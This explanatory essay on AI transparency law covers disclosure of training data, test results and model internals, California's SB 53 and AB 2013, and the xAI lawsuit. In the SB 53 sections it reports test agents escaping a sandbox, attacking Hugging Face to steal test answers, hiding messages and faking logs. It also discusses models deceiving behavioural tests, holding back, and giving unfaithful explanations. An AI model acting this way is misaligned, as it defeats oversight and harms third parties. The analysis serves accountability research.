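# Disclosing AI test results versus explaining model outputs: what regulators can require and what they learn

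## What a company can disclose about an AI system

AI transparency means giving people outside an AI company information about how the company built a system, how the system behaves, and why it produces the outputs it does. Governments began writing it into law in the 2020s, as chatbots and other general-purpose systems spread into offices, schools and public agencies. The European Union and California now have disclosure rules for developers of such systems. These different kinds of information are often described in the same terms. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), a study of what different groups need to know about generative AI, places system cards among the tools of explainability. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Even a thorough system card may not explain why the model gave any particular answer.

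Disclosures about an AI system can cover its training data, its test results or its internals. Training-data disclosure is a statement of what data a developer used to train a model and where the data came from. Test-result disclosure means publishing, or giving to an authority, a record of which tests someone ran on the model and how it did. Internals disclosure is an account of the computation inside the model that produced one particular output.

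In an invented case, a benefits agency uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to sort applications for housing support. The model takes in each form with its attached letters and returns "approve" or "refuse". The agency turns down a woman's application, and she asks why.

The developer's training-data statement lists web pages collected up to a certain month, licensed news archives, and 40,000 of the agency's own past decisions. She learns nothing from it about her own form. Her lawyer might notice that the past decisions come from years when the agency refused an unusually high share of people from one district. That would be a reason to look for bias, but it wouldn't show that bias affected her case.

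The applicant can learn a little more from the test results. Suppose the developer ran the model on 1,000 old applications, 700 from people who qualified and 300 from people who did not. The model wrongly refused 21 of the 700 and rightly refused 270 of the 300. The developer can truthfully advertise that the model refuses only 3 per cent of people who qualify. But 21 of the 291 refusals, about 7 per cent, were wrong. If the old applications resemble the current ones, the applicant now knows roughly how often a refusal like hers is wrong, but not whether hers is.

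An account of the model's internals would show an applicant appealing a refusal what pushed the model towards "refuse". If it was a gap in her rent receipts, she can produce a bank statement, and if it was her surname, she may have grounds for a discrimination claim. No other disclosure would really help her appeal. An official deciding whether the agency may keep using the model would probably learn more from the test results, especially if they gave error rates for different groups of applicants.

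### How a language model produces an output

Disclosing a model's internals is hard because of how developers build it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages. Developers first collect and filter huge amounts of text and other material, much of it from the internet. The next stage is pre-training. The model is a network of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a strength, called a weight. The training software gives the network a stretch of text and has it predict the next word or piece of a word. When the prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. The software repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

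In a second stage, post-training, developers make the model usable by training it further on chosen examples and rewarding outputs that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check for correctness. Finally, they build the model into a product, with standing instructions, filters and perhaps access to a search engine. In the invented case, the agency's instructions about who qualifies would be added at this point.

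When an application arrives, the software converts its text into numbers and passes them through the network layer by layer. The numbers the model computes along the way for this input are called activations. The network's final output is a score for every possible next word. The software picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. Many recent models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. No programmer wrote a rule about rent receipts. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that models learn their own strategies in training, and that these "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

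Publishing the code would not help the applicant much. The code sets out how to multiply and adjust numbers, and it would be much the same for a model that wrote poems. Publishing the weights would come closer to explaining her refusal, but the weights are the same for every applicant. Her refusal came from the weights together with her form. Even a complete record of the activations, the values the model computed from her form, would be an enormous list of unlabelled numbers. Models spread information across many units, so nobody can point to the unit for "rent arrears". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a specific output.

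Yoo (2024) argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI* that even readable code, on its own, gives regulators an incomplete picture of a system's real-world behaviour. A list of an algorithm's variables will show whether it uses race or gender, but not whether it relies on a neutral-looking proxy for them. The list can also wrongly suggest discrimination, since a developer may include race explicitly to correct for bias in the training data. Yoo concludes that regulators also need information about the data, the tests before release and the system's behaviour afterwards.

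A model's stated reasons may not be faithful, meaning that they may not name what caused its output. Anthropic's researchers traced how its model Claude added 36 and 59 and found two calculations running in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other working out the last digit. When asked how it had reached the correct answer, 95, Claude instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Such tracing is part of interpretability, the research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal numbers. If the agency's model adds "income above the limit" to its refusal, that phrase is also an output and needs checking like any other.

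### Three questions to ask of a disclosure

A company can disclose only information that exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* usefully distinguishes what developers know but often keep to themselves from what nobody knows. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up and how their models did on internal tests. Neither they nor other scientists know why a model produced a given output. A legislature can order a company to disclose what it knows, but if the law demands an explanation nobody has, the company will either give no answer or make one up. The legislature could still forbid the use of unexplainable systems for certain decisions.

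Companies keep much of what they do know private. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 items of information and found an average of 40, down from 58 the year before. Some of that fall may come from a revised list of items and from newly added companies such as xAI. Some of it came from companies disclosing less than before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Training data, how people use the models, and the effects of that use were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, but IBM scored 95, which suggests that extensive disclosure is possible for a company in this business.

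Disclosures can also be hard for outsiders to check. A company can easily state that a model used no personal data, but according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), individual users have no tools for testing that claim comprehensively. A developer could offer to say whether a given document was in the training set, but outsiders would need access to the training data to verify the answers, and existing policy often does not require developers to give it. Wan and colleagues found that companies also publish many evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do under set conditions), but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Without that information, a high score may reflect ability, or the model may have already seen the answers in training.

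Finally, the information may not answer the regulator's question, which is usually about societal impact, meaning the effect of a system's use on groups of people or institutions. For example, the regulator may want to know whether the agency is wrongly refusing support, and to whom. Tests before release are an unreliable guide to this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which researchers tuned models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Yoo gives an older example from car safety. Seat belts passed their crash test but failed when testers moved the weight, which changed the angle of the strain on the anchors, so anyone reading the first result would have needed to know where the weight was.

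### Who gets to see it

What a company can disclose also depends on who is asking. The public, including journalists, academics and the people a system affects, sees only what the company publishes or the law requires to be made public. A regulator may be able to demand documents, and sometimes data or code, but confidentiality rules often stop it from sharing them. An auditor bound by confidentiality is an outside expert to whom the company gives access on agreed terms.

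In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for relying more on auditors to oversee frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. They argue that publication is not enough, because many details that bear on safety are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret, and that companies should not judge their own work. They propose four levels of assurance for audits. The best current practice is at level one, and only a level-four audit could rule out serious deception by the company. Levels three and four are not yet feasible. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report, while everyone else might get a summary or a redacted version.

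Three 2026 assessments by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, show how much the terms of access and publication can vary. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes published their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review and did neither, but the reviewers worked solely from the company's own internal report. METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help rival developers move faster.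 METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. Readers therefore have an outside assessment, but they have to trust METR for much of it.

### The claim, and an objection to how people frame it

All this suggests that governments can already require companies to disclose training data and test results, but cannot yet require them to disclose the internal reasons for an output. This limit depends on the kind of model. If the agency had used a scoring model that adds up points for a dozen listed facts, as some lenders do, the score sheet would itself have been the reason for the refusal.

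Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) argue in *Reclaiming transparency* that talk of "black boxes" has changed what people mean by transparency, in a way that suits companies. In its older sense, which they call the logic of disclosure, transparency lets outsiders see the documents or data for themselves. Under what they call the logic of communication, whoever holds the information describes it and chooses what to include. Their precedent is the European Central Bank, which resisted releasing raw material by arguing that real transparency meant explaining its decisions clearly. In their view, the debate about AI changed in the same way. Because neural networks are hard to understand even when opened, scholars and officials began asking for explanations, which a company can supply while keeping its data, code and design choices secret.

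Those explanations are often weak, too. A typical post hoc explanation, meaning one produced after the decision, comes from a second, simpler model that imitates the original but may rely on entirely different features. Two methods applied to the same decision can name different causes, and the company can choose between them without anyone checking. Busuioc and colleagues borrow the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that a perfectly faithful explanation would be identical to the model, so nobody would need the model.

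In their leading example, which is a real case, the Dutch tax authorities used a learning algorithm to help assess childcare benefits, and it disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Families went bankrupt and thousands of children went into foster care. People who challenged decisions were told that officials could not access the algorithm's inputs. The Netherlands Court of Auditors later reported that ministries which had outsourced their algorithms knew little about them and referred questions to the supplier. This ignorance came from how the ministries had arranged the work, so better science would not have prevented it.

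The article by Busuioc and colleagues is a limited guide to the present because it analyses a draft of the EU's AI Act, not the law as passed, and its examples are mostly systems that score or flag people. It also quotes a standard objection from the legal and computing scholar Joshua Kroll and co-authors, that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient and can help tax cheats game the system. Busuioc and colleagues answer that ordinary citizens need not understand the code themselves so long as journalists, academics and regulators can examine it and raise the alarm. For language models, the sceptics are right that disclosure is not sufficient, since even full publication would not tell the refused applicant why she was refused. But the article's complaint about secrecy by choice applies in full to training data and test results, which companies have and often withhold.

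Busuioc and colleagues want public bodies to make suppliers give up secrecy as a condition of sale. They also want public bodies to ask, before buying, whether a model that people can read would do the job as well, which they believe is true of many public-sector tasks. A points system, which people can read, may well be enough for the boxes on a housing form. But it may not be able to process the attached letters, so an agency that wants software to handle those too may need a language model.

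## California's SB 53 and the case for disclosing test results first

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in April 2025 that lawmakers deciding what to require of AI companies should start with safety practices and tests. He wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that it did not yet make sense to require companies to examine the inside of their models, because it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do".

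Amodei hoped such an examination would one day work like a medical scan, showing whether a model tended to lie or seek power and where its safeguards were weak. Anthropic's researchers had already found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model. A feature is a combination of the network's units that corresponds to a concept people can recognise. But Amodei thought even a small model might hold a billion concepts or more, so the researchers had found perhaps 3 per cent. A law requiring a scan would have had to specify which features to look for and what result counts as a pass, and nobody knew enough to specify either.

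Companies already had safety policies and test results. Amodei wanted the law to make them disclose their policies and how they carried them out, including any use of interpretability to test a model before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and outsiders could see which companies behaved more responsibly. He also said he would bet on a reliable way to scan models arriving within five to ten years.

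In a footnote to the same essay, though, Amodei conceded that a model's behaviour is unreliable evidence of deception, one of the dangers he was writing about. Testers look for deception by interacting with the model, and a deceptive model can deceive them too. He compared this to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may teach you something but is clearly unreliable.

A regulator can learn very little from such a test. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models would deceive their developers, that honest models pass a test for deception 95 per cent of the time, and that deceptive models hide well enough to pass 90 per cent of the time. Then 855 honest models and 90 deceptive ones pass. Deceptive models are 10 per cent of all the models and 9.5 per cent of those that pass, so a pass barely changes the probability that a model is deceptive.

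Tests of ability are more informative. A model that writes a working cyberattack in a test is able to write one, regardless of how it behaves elsewhere. A failure is weaker evidence, because the tester may have prompted the model badly or the model may have held back, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Amodei was probably right about what a law could require in 2025, but officials will learn more from test results about a model's abilities than about how it will behave.

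### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature had already tried to go further than disclosure with SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most capable models to determine whether their products could lead to mass death or cripple public infrastructure. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, it would also have required yearly outside audits and a kill switch. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, after eight California members of Congress wrote to him that its concerns were "hypothetical".

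Newsom then set up an expert working group, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists provisions of the old bill that the new one left out, including the kill switch, which critics had called technically infeasible, and safety duties that applied before training began. One draft of SB 53 still required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030. According to a California Assembly analysis, the delay was meant to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require these audits.

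The "trust but verify" approach responds to a dilemma for lawmakers, who may lock in rules that don't work if they act early or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes SB 53 as a way to produce the evidence that later laws will need. Companies hold most of the expertise, so SB 53 relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies are then supposed to check the companies' claims.

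### What the law requires

SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which the statute defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

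The tests and plans covered by the law concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. If the model in the invented housing agency case wrongly refused thousands of people, the law would not require the developer to report it.

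SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, and how it uses outside assessors, protects the model's weights from theft, and handles risks from using its own models internally. The law leaves the content of all these to the developer. A later California Assembly analysis noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

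Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report must include the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may put all of this in its system card.

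This part of SB 53 amounts to test-result disclosure, but a company only has to summarise its results. It doesn't have to publish a test's questions, scores or conditions, so Wan and colleagues' complaint that outsiders can't repeat companies' evaluations could apply even to a report that fully complies. A company that used no outside evaluators can simply report that. SB 53 also doesn't require companies to explain the computation behind an output, and a separate California law, AB 2013, covers training data.

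SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The term covers unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model with the same result, and actual harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it.

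The public doesn't see incident reports or the summaries that large developers must send the emergency office, normally every three months, about catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law exempts both from California's public-records act, and the office receives them through a confidential portal. Members of the public can also use the portal to report incidents, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. From January 2027, the office must produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined.

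SB 53 lets companies redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. It also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the Attorney General.

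A large developer that breaks the law or its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. That maximum is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large. Smaller frontier developers have duties too, but they don't appear in the penalty clause.

SB 53 gives no official the right to inspect a model or rerun a company's tests. To check a company's claims, the state must rely on employees who come forward, the company's own reports, and whatever investigative powers the Attorney General has under other laws.

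New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, but according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, it lacks California's protection for whistleblowers. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires an independent third party to audit a developer's safety practices. California took such a requirement out of its own legislation, and Dunne (2026) notes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that no other US jurisdiction has one. An auditor can compare what a company does with what it committed to in its framework, which a reader of the published documents usually can't.

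### The first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and within weeks a watchdog group, the Midas Project, drew on OpenAI's published documents to allege that the company had violated the law by breaking its own framework. OpenAI had classed its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as a "high" cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. The framework called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage at that level, and the group saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

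OpenAI answered that it needed those safeguards only if a high-risk model could also work independently for long periods, and that this model had shown no such ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range independence. It had relied instead on substitute tests, backed up by its own experts' judgement. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the episode embarrassing because the law only requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it, and follow it. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

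The Midas Project could make its case only because the framework and the system card were both public, which counts in the law's favour. But OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, and ran the tests that determined whether it applied, so outsiders could use the published documents to argue about the wording but not to establish what the model could do.

A more serious case followed in July, when OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on experimental agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little human direction. Hundreds of these agents got out of the test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, apparently to steal the test answers. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) puts the number at about 700 agents over two and a half days and reports that they gained access to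 five customer datasets. KQED reported that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this, according to the state. Jonathan Snow, an official at the emergency office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The state's reading of the clause on deception is open to argument. The agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like an attempt to defeat monitoring. They did this during a test, but the law excludes only tests designed to elicit the deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. The state's position probably depends on the further condition that the deception materially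 increase catastrophic risk, and the law does not define how to measure that increase.

The public learned what happened from OpenAI and from investigators it chose to let in, on terms that kept them from judging the company's response. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Later that month, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. The company had opposed SB 1047 and had not supported SB 53 until Newsom signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

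Enforcement came through older law. In February, Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability programme (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). After the attack, his office opened a formal investigation. It served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September and sued on 16 November. The cover of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not SB 53. The office seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, court orders, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. It accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that its experiments were under strict control while missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped.

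The complaint also offers a rare measure of how much a company leaves out when it chooses what to disclose. The state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, the public knew of about a third of them at most. The state learned the larger number through its investigation, apparently not through the reports SB 53 requires.

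In November, Public Citizen and three other private groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, also under the Unfair Competition Law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They couldn't seek penalties under SB 53 because only the Attorney General can do that.

Two think-tank reports from the autumn nevertheless defend the basic approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written by John Bailey for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step. They also conclude that California needs to strengthen the network of people and organisations that can evaluate models, make sure the government hears enough about serious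 incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They leave open some fairly basic questions for a law already in force, such as which companies it should cover and how detailed a framework should be. Several contributors to their report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the answers. One writer now works at the emergency office, another at Anthropic, and an adviser works at OpenAI.

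### Which models the law covers

In 2025 the threshold of 10^26 operations seemed a reasonable way to pick out the most capable models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded it. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had used fewer operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

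If Kaplan counted computation as the law does, those models are not frontier models in California. Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report when it released one. It also would not have to report an incident involving one, since the statute only encourages reports about models below the threshold. Anthropic can still publish system cards for them voluntarily, as it did before SB 53. But Kaplan's count may differ from the legal one, which includes the original training run and all later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, even when a developer builds on an earlier model.

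As training methods improve, a fixed compute threshold misses more models that are as capable as those it used to cover. Suppose training a model to a given level of ability takes 2 × 10^26 operations one year, and better methods cut that to a third by the next. The newer model needs about 7 × 10^25 operations, which is below the law's threshold of 10^26. The law does not cover it, even though it can do everything the older model could, including anything dangerous.

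Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have typically been too high. A journalist or official relying on them could easily think the law covers a model when it doesn't, and only the company has the figures to correct the mistake.

By January 2027 and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change SB 53's definitions, though only the legislature can change them. The department has to consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered, and whether developers can know before training begins. Defining frontier models by measured ability, the most obvious alternative, would conflict with those aims because nobody can test a model before it exists. A bill in Michigan would instead cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason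 Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. That would at least keep a large developer under the law when its training became more efficient.

### Too weak, or too much

Some critics say SB 53 does too little to verify companies' claims. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. That prediction was largely right in the first year. A watchdog group raised the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, and the state opened its investigation only after the Hugging Face attack became public. Researchers at Georgetown's Massive Data Institute add that transparency may become "a ceiling" unless the people who receive the disclosures can vet them.

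By June 2026 Amodei agreed that disclosure was no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explained that Anthropic had supported transparency laws first because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. Detailed rules might have burdened companies and still missed the real dangers, while disclosure would provide evidence for better-targeted laws. He now thought there was enough evidence, above all because one of Anthropic's own models, Claude Mythos Preview, had shown that frontier models pose serious risks to cybersecurity.

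Amodei now proposed regulating AI the way aircraft are regulated. A qualified third party would have to test powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the results showed unacceptable risk. The company would no longer be the only judge of its own model, which was the weakness that the Midas Project's complaint exposed. But the weakness in Amodei's 2025 footnote would remain. An outside tester who looks for loss of control by watching how a model behaves can be deceived just as the developer can, and the proposals he lists include no duty to examine a model's internals. The proposals would also apply only to models above a threshold of computation. If lawmakers chose California's figure, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026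 would not have to be tested.

Other critics think SB 53 already requires too much. The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that detailed transparency reports could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities and that compliance could be a heavy burden. The trade-secret worry seems overstated because companies may redact and need only summarise. The burden is probably modest for the companies with the most duties, because they earn more than $500 million a year and most already published frameworks and system cards.

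The argument about who should regulate is harder to dismiss. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, argue that the US Constitution leaves the national AI market to Congress and lets states police harmful uses within their borders. They thought many state bills, including proposals then before California and New York, risked imposing costs on the rest of the country that far outweigh any local benefit. They were writing for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, but developers do release the same model in every state, and a dozen definitions of "frontier" would be a nuisance without improving safety. So far the states have mostly avoided this by copying one another. Dunne thinks the laws of California, New York and Illinois look intentionally coordinated, and OpenAI favours what it calls "reverse federalism", in which compatible state laws eventually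 become the national standard.

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, but under agreements that date from 2024, federal testers can try leading developers' models before release. They work at the Commerce Department, in what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Amodei's June essay also welcomed an executive order from the Trump administration as an incremental move towards a greater role for government. A federal tester with access to the model doesn't have to trust a company's summary, an advantage SB 53 doesn't give California's officials. But the public learns little from these tests. A group like the Midas Project would have no framework or results to compare, and few outsiders could tell if the testers missed something or kept quiet about it.

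Federal law may soon limit what states can require. A bipartisan draft of a Great American AI Act would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody has formally introduced it yet. California's legislators opened their new session in December by proposing more AI rules, including independent oversight of frontier developers.

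## Training-data disclosure in California and the European Union

A separate California law on training data, AB 2013, covers many more companies than SB 53 because it has no threshold for computation or revenue. Anyone who develops a generative AI system (one that produces text, images or other content) and offers it to Californians must post a summary of its training data online, even if the system is free. Newsom signed the law in September 2024. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to systems released since the start of 2022. Popular AI (2026), a newsletter, notes in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that developers must also post a summary before any update that materially changes how a system performs, which can include retraining. The law exempts systems that only provide security or operate aircraft, and defence systems that only federal bodies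 can use.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the twelve subjects that a summary must cover:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. how many data points they contain, for which a general range is enough
4. what types of data points they contain
5. whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
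6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, meaning data about consumers as a group
9. whether the developer cleaned or altered the data, and why
10. when the developer collected the data, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used the data
12. whether the developer used synthetic data, which software generates for the purpose

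A developer can answer yes or no to five of the twelve items, which cover copyright, purchase, personal information, consumer information and synthetic data. The statute requires a "high-level summary" but doesn't define how detailed it must be. Judy Hanwen Shen and colleagues at Stanford recount in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that the bill first required "a description" of the data. Legislators weakened this to a "high-level summary" after opponents complained about trade secrets and technical feasibility, and later allowed ranges in place of exact counts.

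The EU's AI Act requires a similar public summary from providers of general-purpose models, covering the types of data and whether copyright protects any of it. In July 2025 the European Commission issued a template for these summaries, which providers had to post on their websites from 2 August 2025. The Commission's power to impose fines began a year later. Readers can compare two companies' answers because the template is the same for both, whereas California lets each company choose its own format.

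The AI Act also regulates the quality of training data in some cases. Developers of high-risk systems, such as those for health care or criminal justice, must use data that is sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. AB 2013 requires companies to describe their training data but sets no standard for its quality.

### What companies have published

OpenAI's short summary for California lists "publicly available data, data that we partner with third parties to access", information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. According to Popular AI, the summary groups the data for all of OpenAI's systems together and dates the start of collection to about 2018. Almost any developer of a large language model could post much the same list.

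Google covers everything from its advertising tools to YouTube and its Gemini models in one brief statement. The company says its datasets "may include" copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, which doesn't answer whether they do, as the law requires. Google does acknowledge that some of the datasets contain personal information.

Anthropic gives the most detail of the three companies. It tries to address every item and describes some of its methods for acquiring and processing data. But Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the summaries is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, or to change how companies train their models.

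### xAI's challenge

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and said its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint). xAI has nevertheless posted a summary of its own, which names broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material.

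The trade-secret argument rests on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property, which can include trade secrets, without just compensation. Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that such a claim depends on whether the owner could reasonably expect confidentiality when it developed the information. The law reaches back to 2022, which helps xAI because a company that built a dataset that year couldn't have known about a law passed in 2024. AB 2013 also has no provision for redacting trade secrets, unlike SB 53.

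But xAI also has to show that the law would make it reveal an actual secret. OpenAI and Anthropic had posted general summaries without apparent difficulty, and if the state accepts those, xAI will struggle to explain why its summary must reveal more. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that District Judge Jesus Bernal found the claim too abstract. He still let the case continue, because the state would not rule out enforcing the law against xAI.

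xAI's other main argument is that the law compels it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. Much depends on how strictly the courts examine the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which California would need a compelling interest and a law tightly fitted to it. California says the summaries are factual information about a product, which a government can require more easily. In its appeal brief the state called them "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

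On 4 March 2026 Bernal refused to block the law while the case proceeds. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech and applied an intermediate test, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information. Someone might want to know, for example, whether a model was trained on medical data before relying on it for medical questions. xAI had also argued that the law indirectly attempted to influence its models' viewpoints, but Bernal found nothing in the text to support that. He was not persuaded that the law was too vague either, and noted that xAI used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint.

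Bernal still saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on free speech, because evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers. California's best answer to the trade-secret claim is that the law requires only general descriptions, but its answer to the free-speech claim is that those descriptions help people choose a product. A summary like OpenAI's supports California's answer on trade secrets but weakens its answer on free speech.

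The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. The proceedings before Bernal are on hold, and companies must still post their summaries. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so a ruling may leave the constitutional questions open. Sokhansanj warns that if the courts accept xAI's free-speech theory, SB 53 and many disclosure rules outside AI could also be in danger.

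### Looking for one book

A novelist may want to know whether a company trained its chatbot on her 2019 novel. Shen and colleagues sort disclosures into levels by what the developer provides. At level 1 the developer describes the data, and at level 2 it gives access to the data.

| Level | What the developer provides | What the novelist learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: dataset information | Size, sources, types of content, processing | Whether the data includes copyrighted books |
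| 1b: supply-chain information | How the developer acquired the data, from whom, and under what licence | Whether the developer licensed books, and perhaps from which publishers |
| 2a: membership access | A yes or no for any document she submits | Whether her novel is in the data, if the answer is true |
| 2b: subset access | Samples or portions of the data | Something only if her novel is in the portion |
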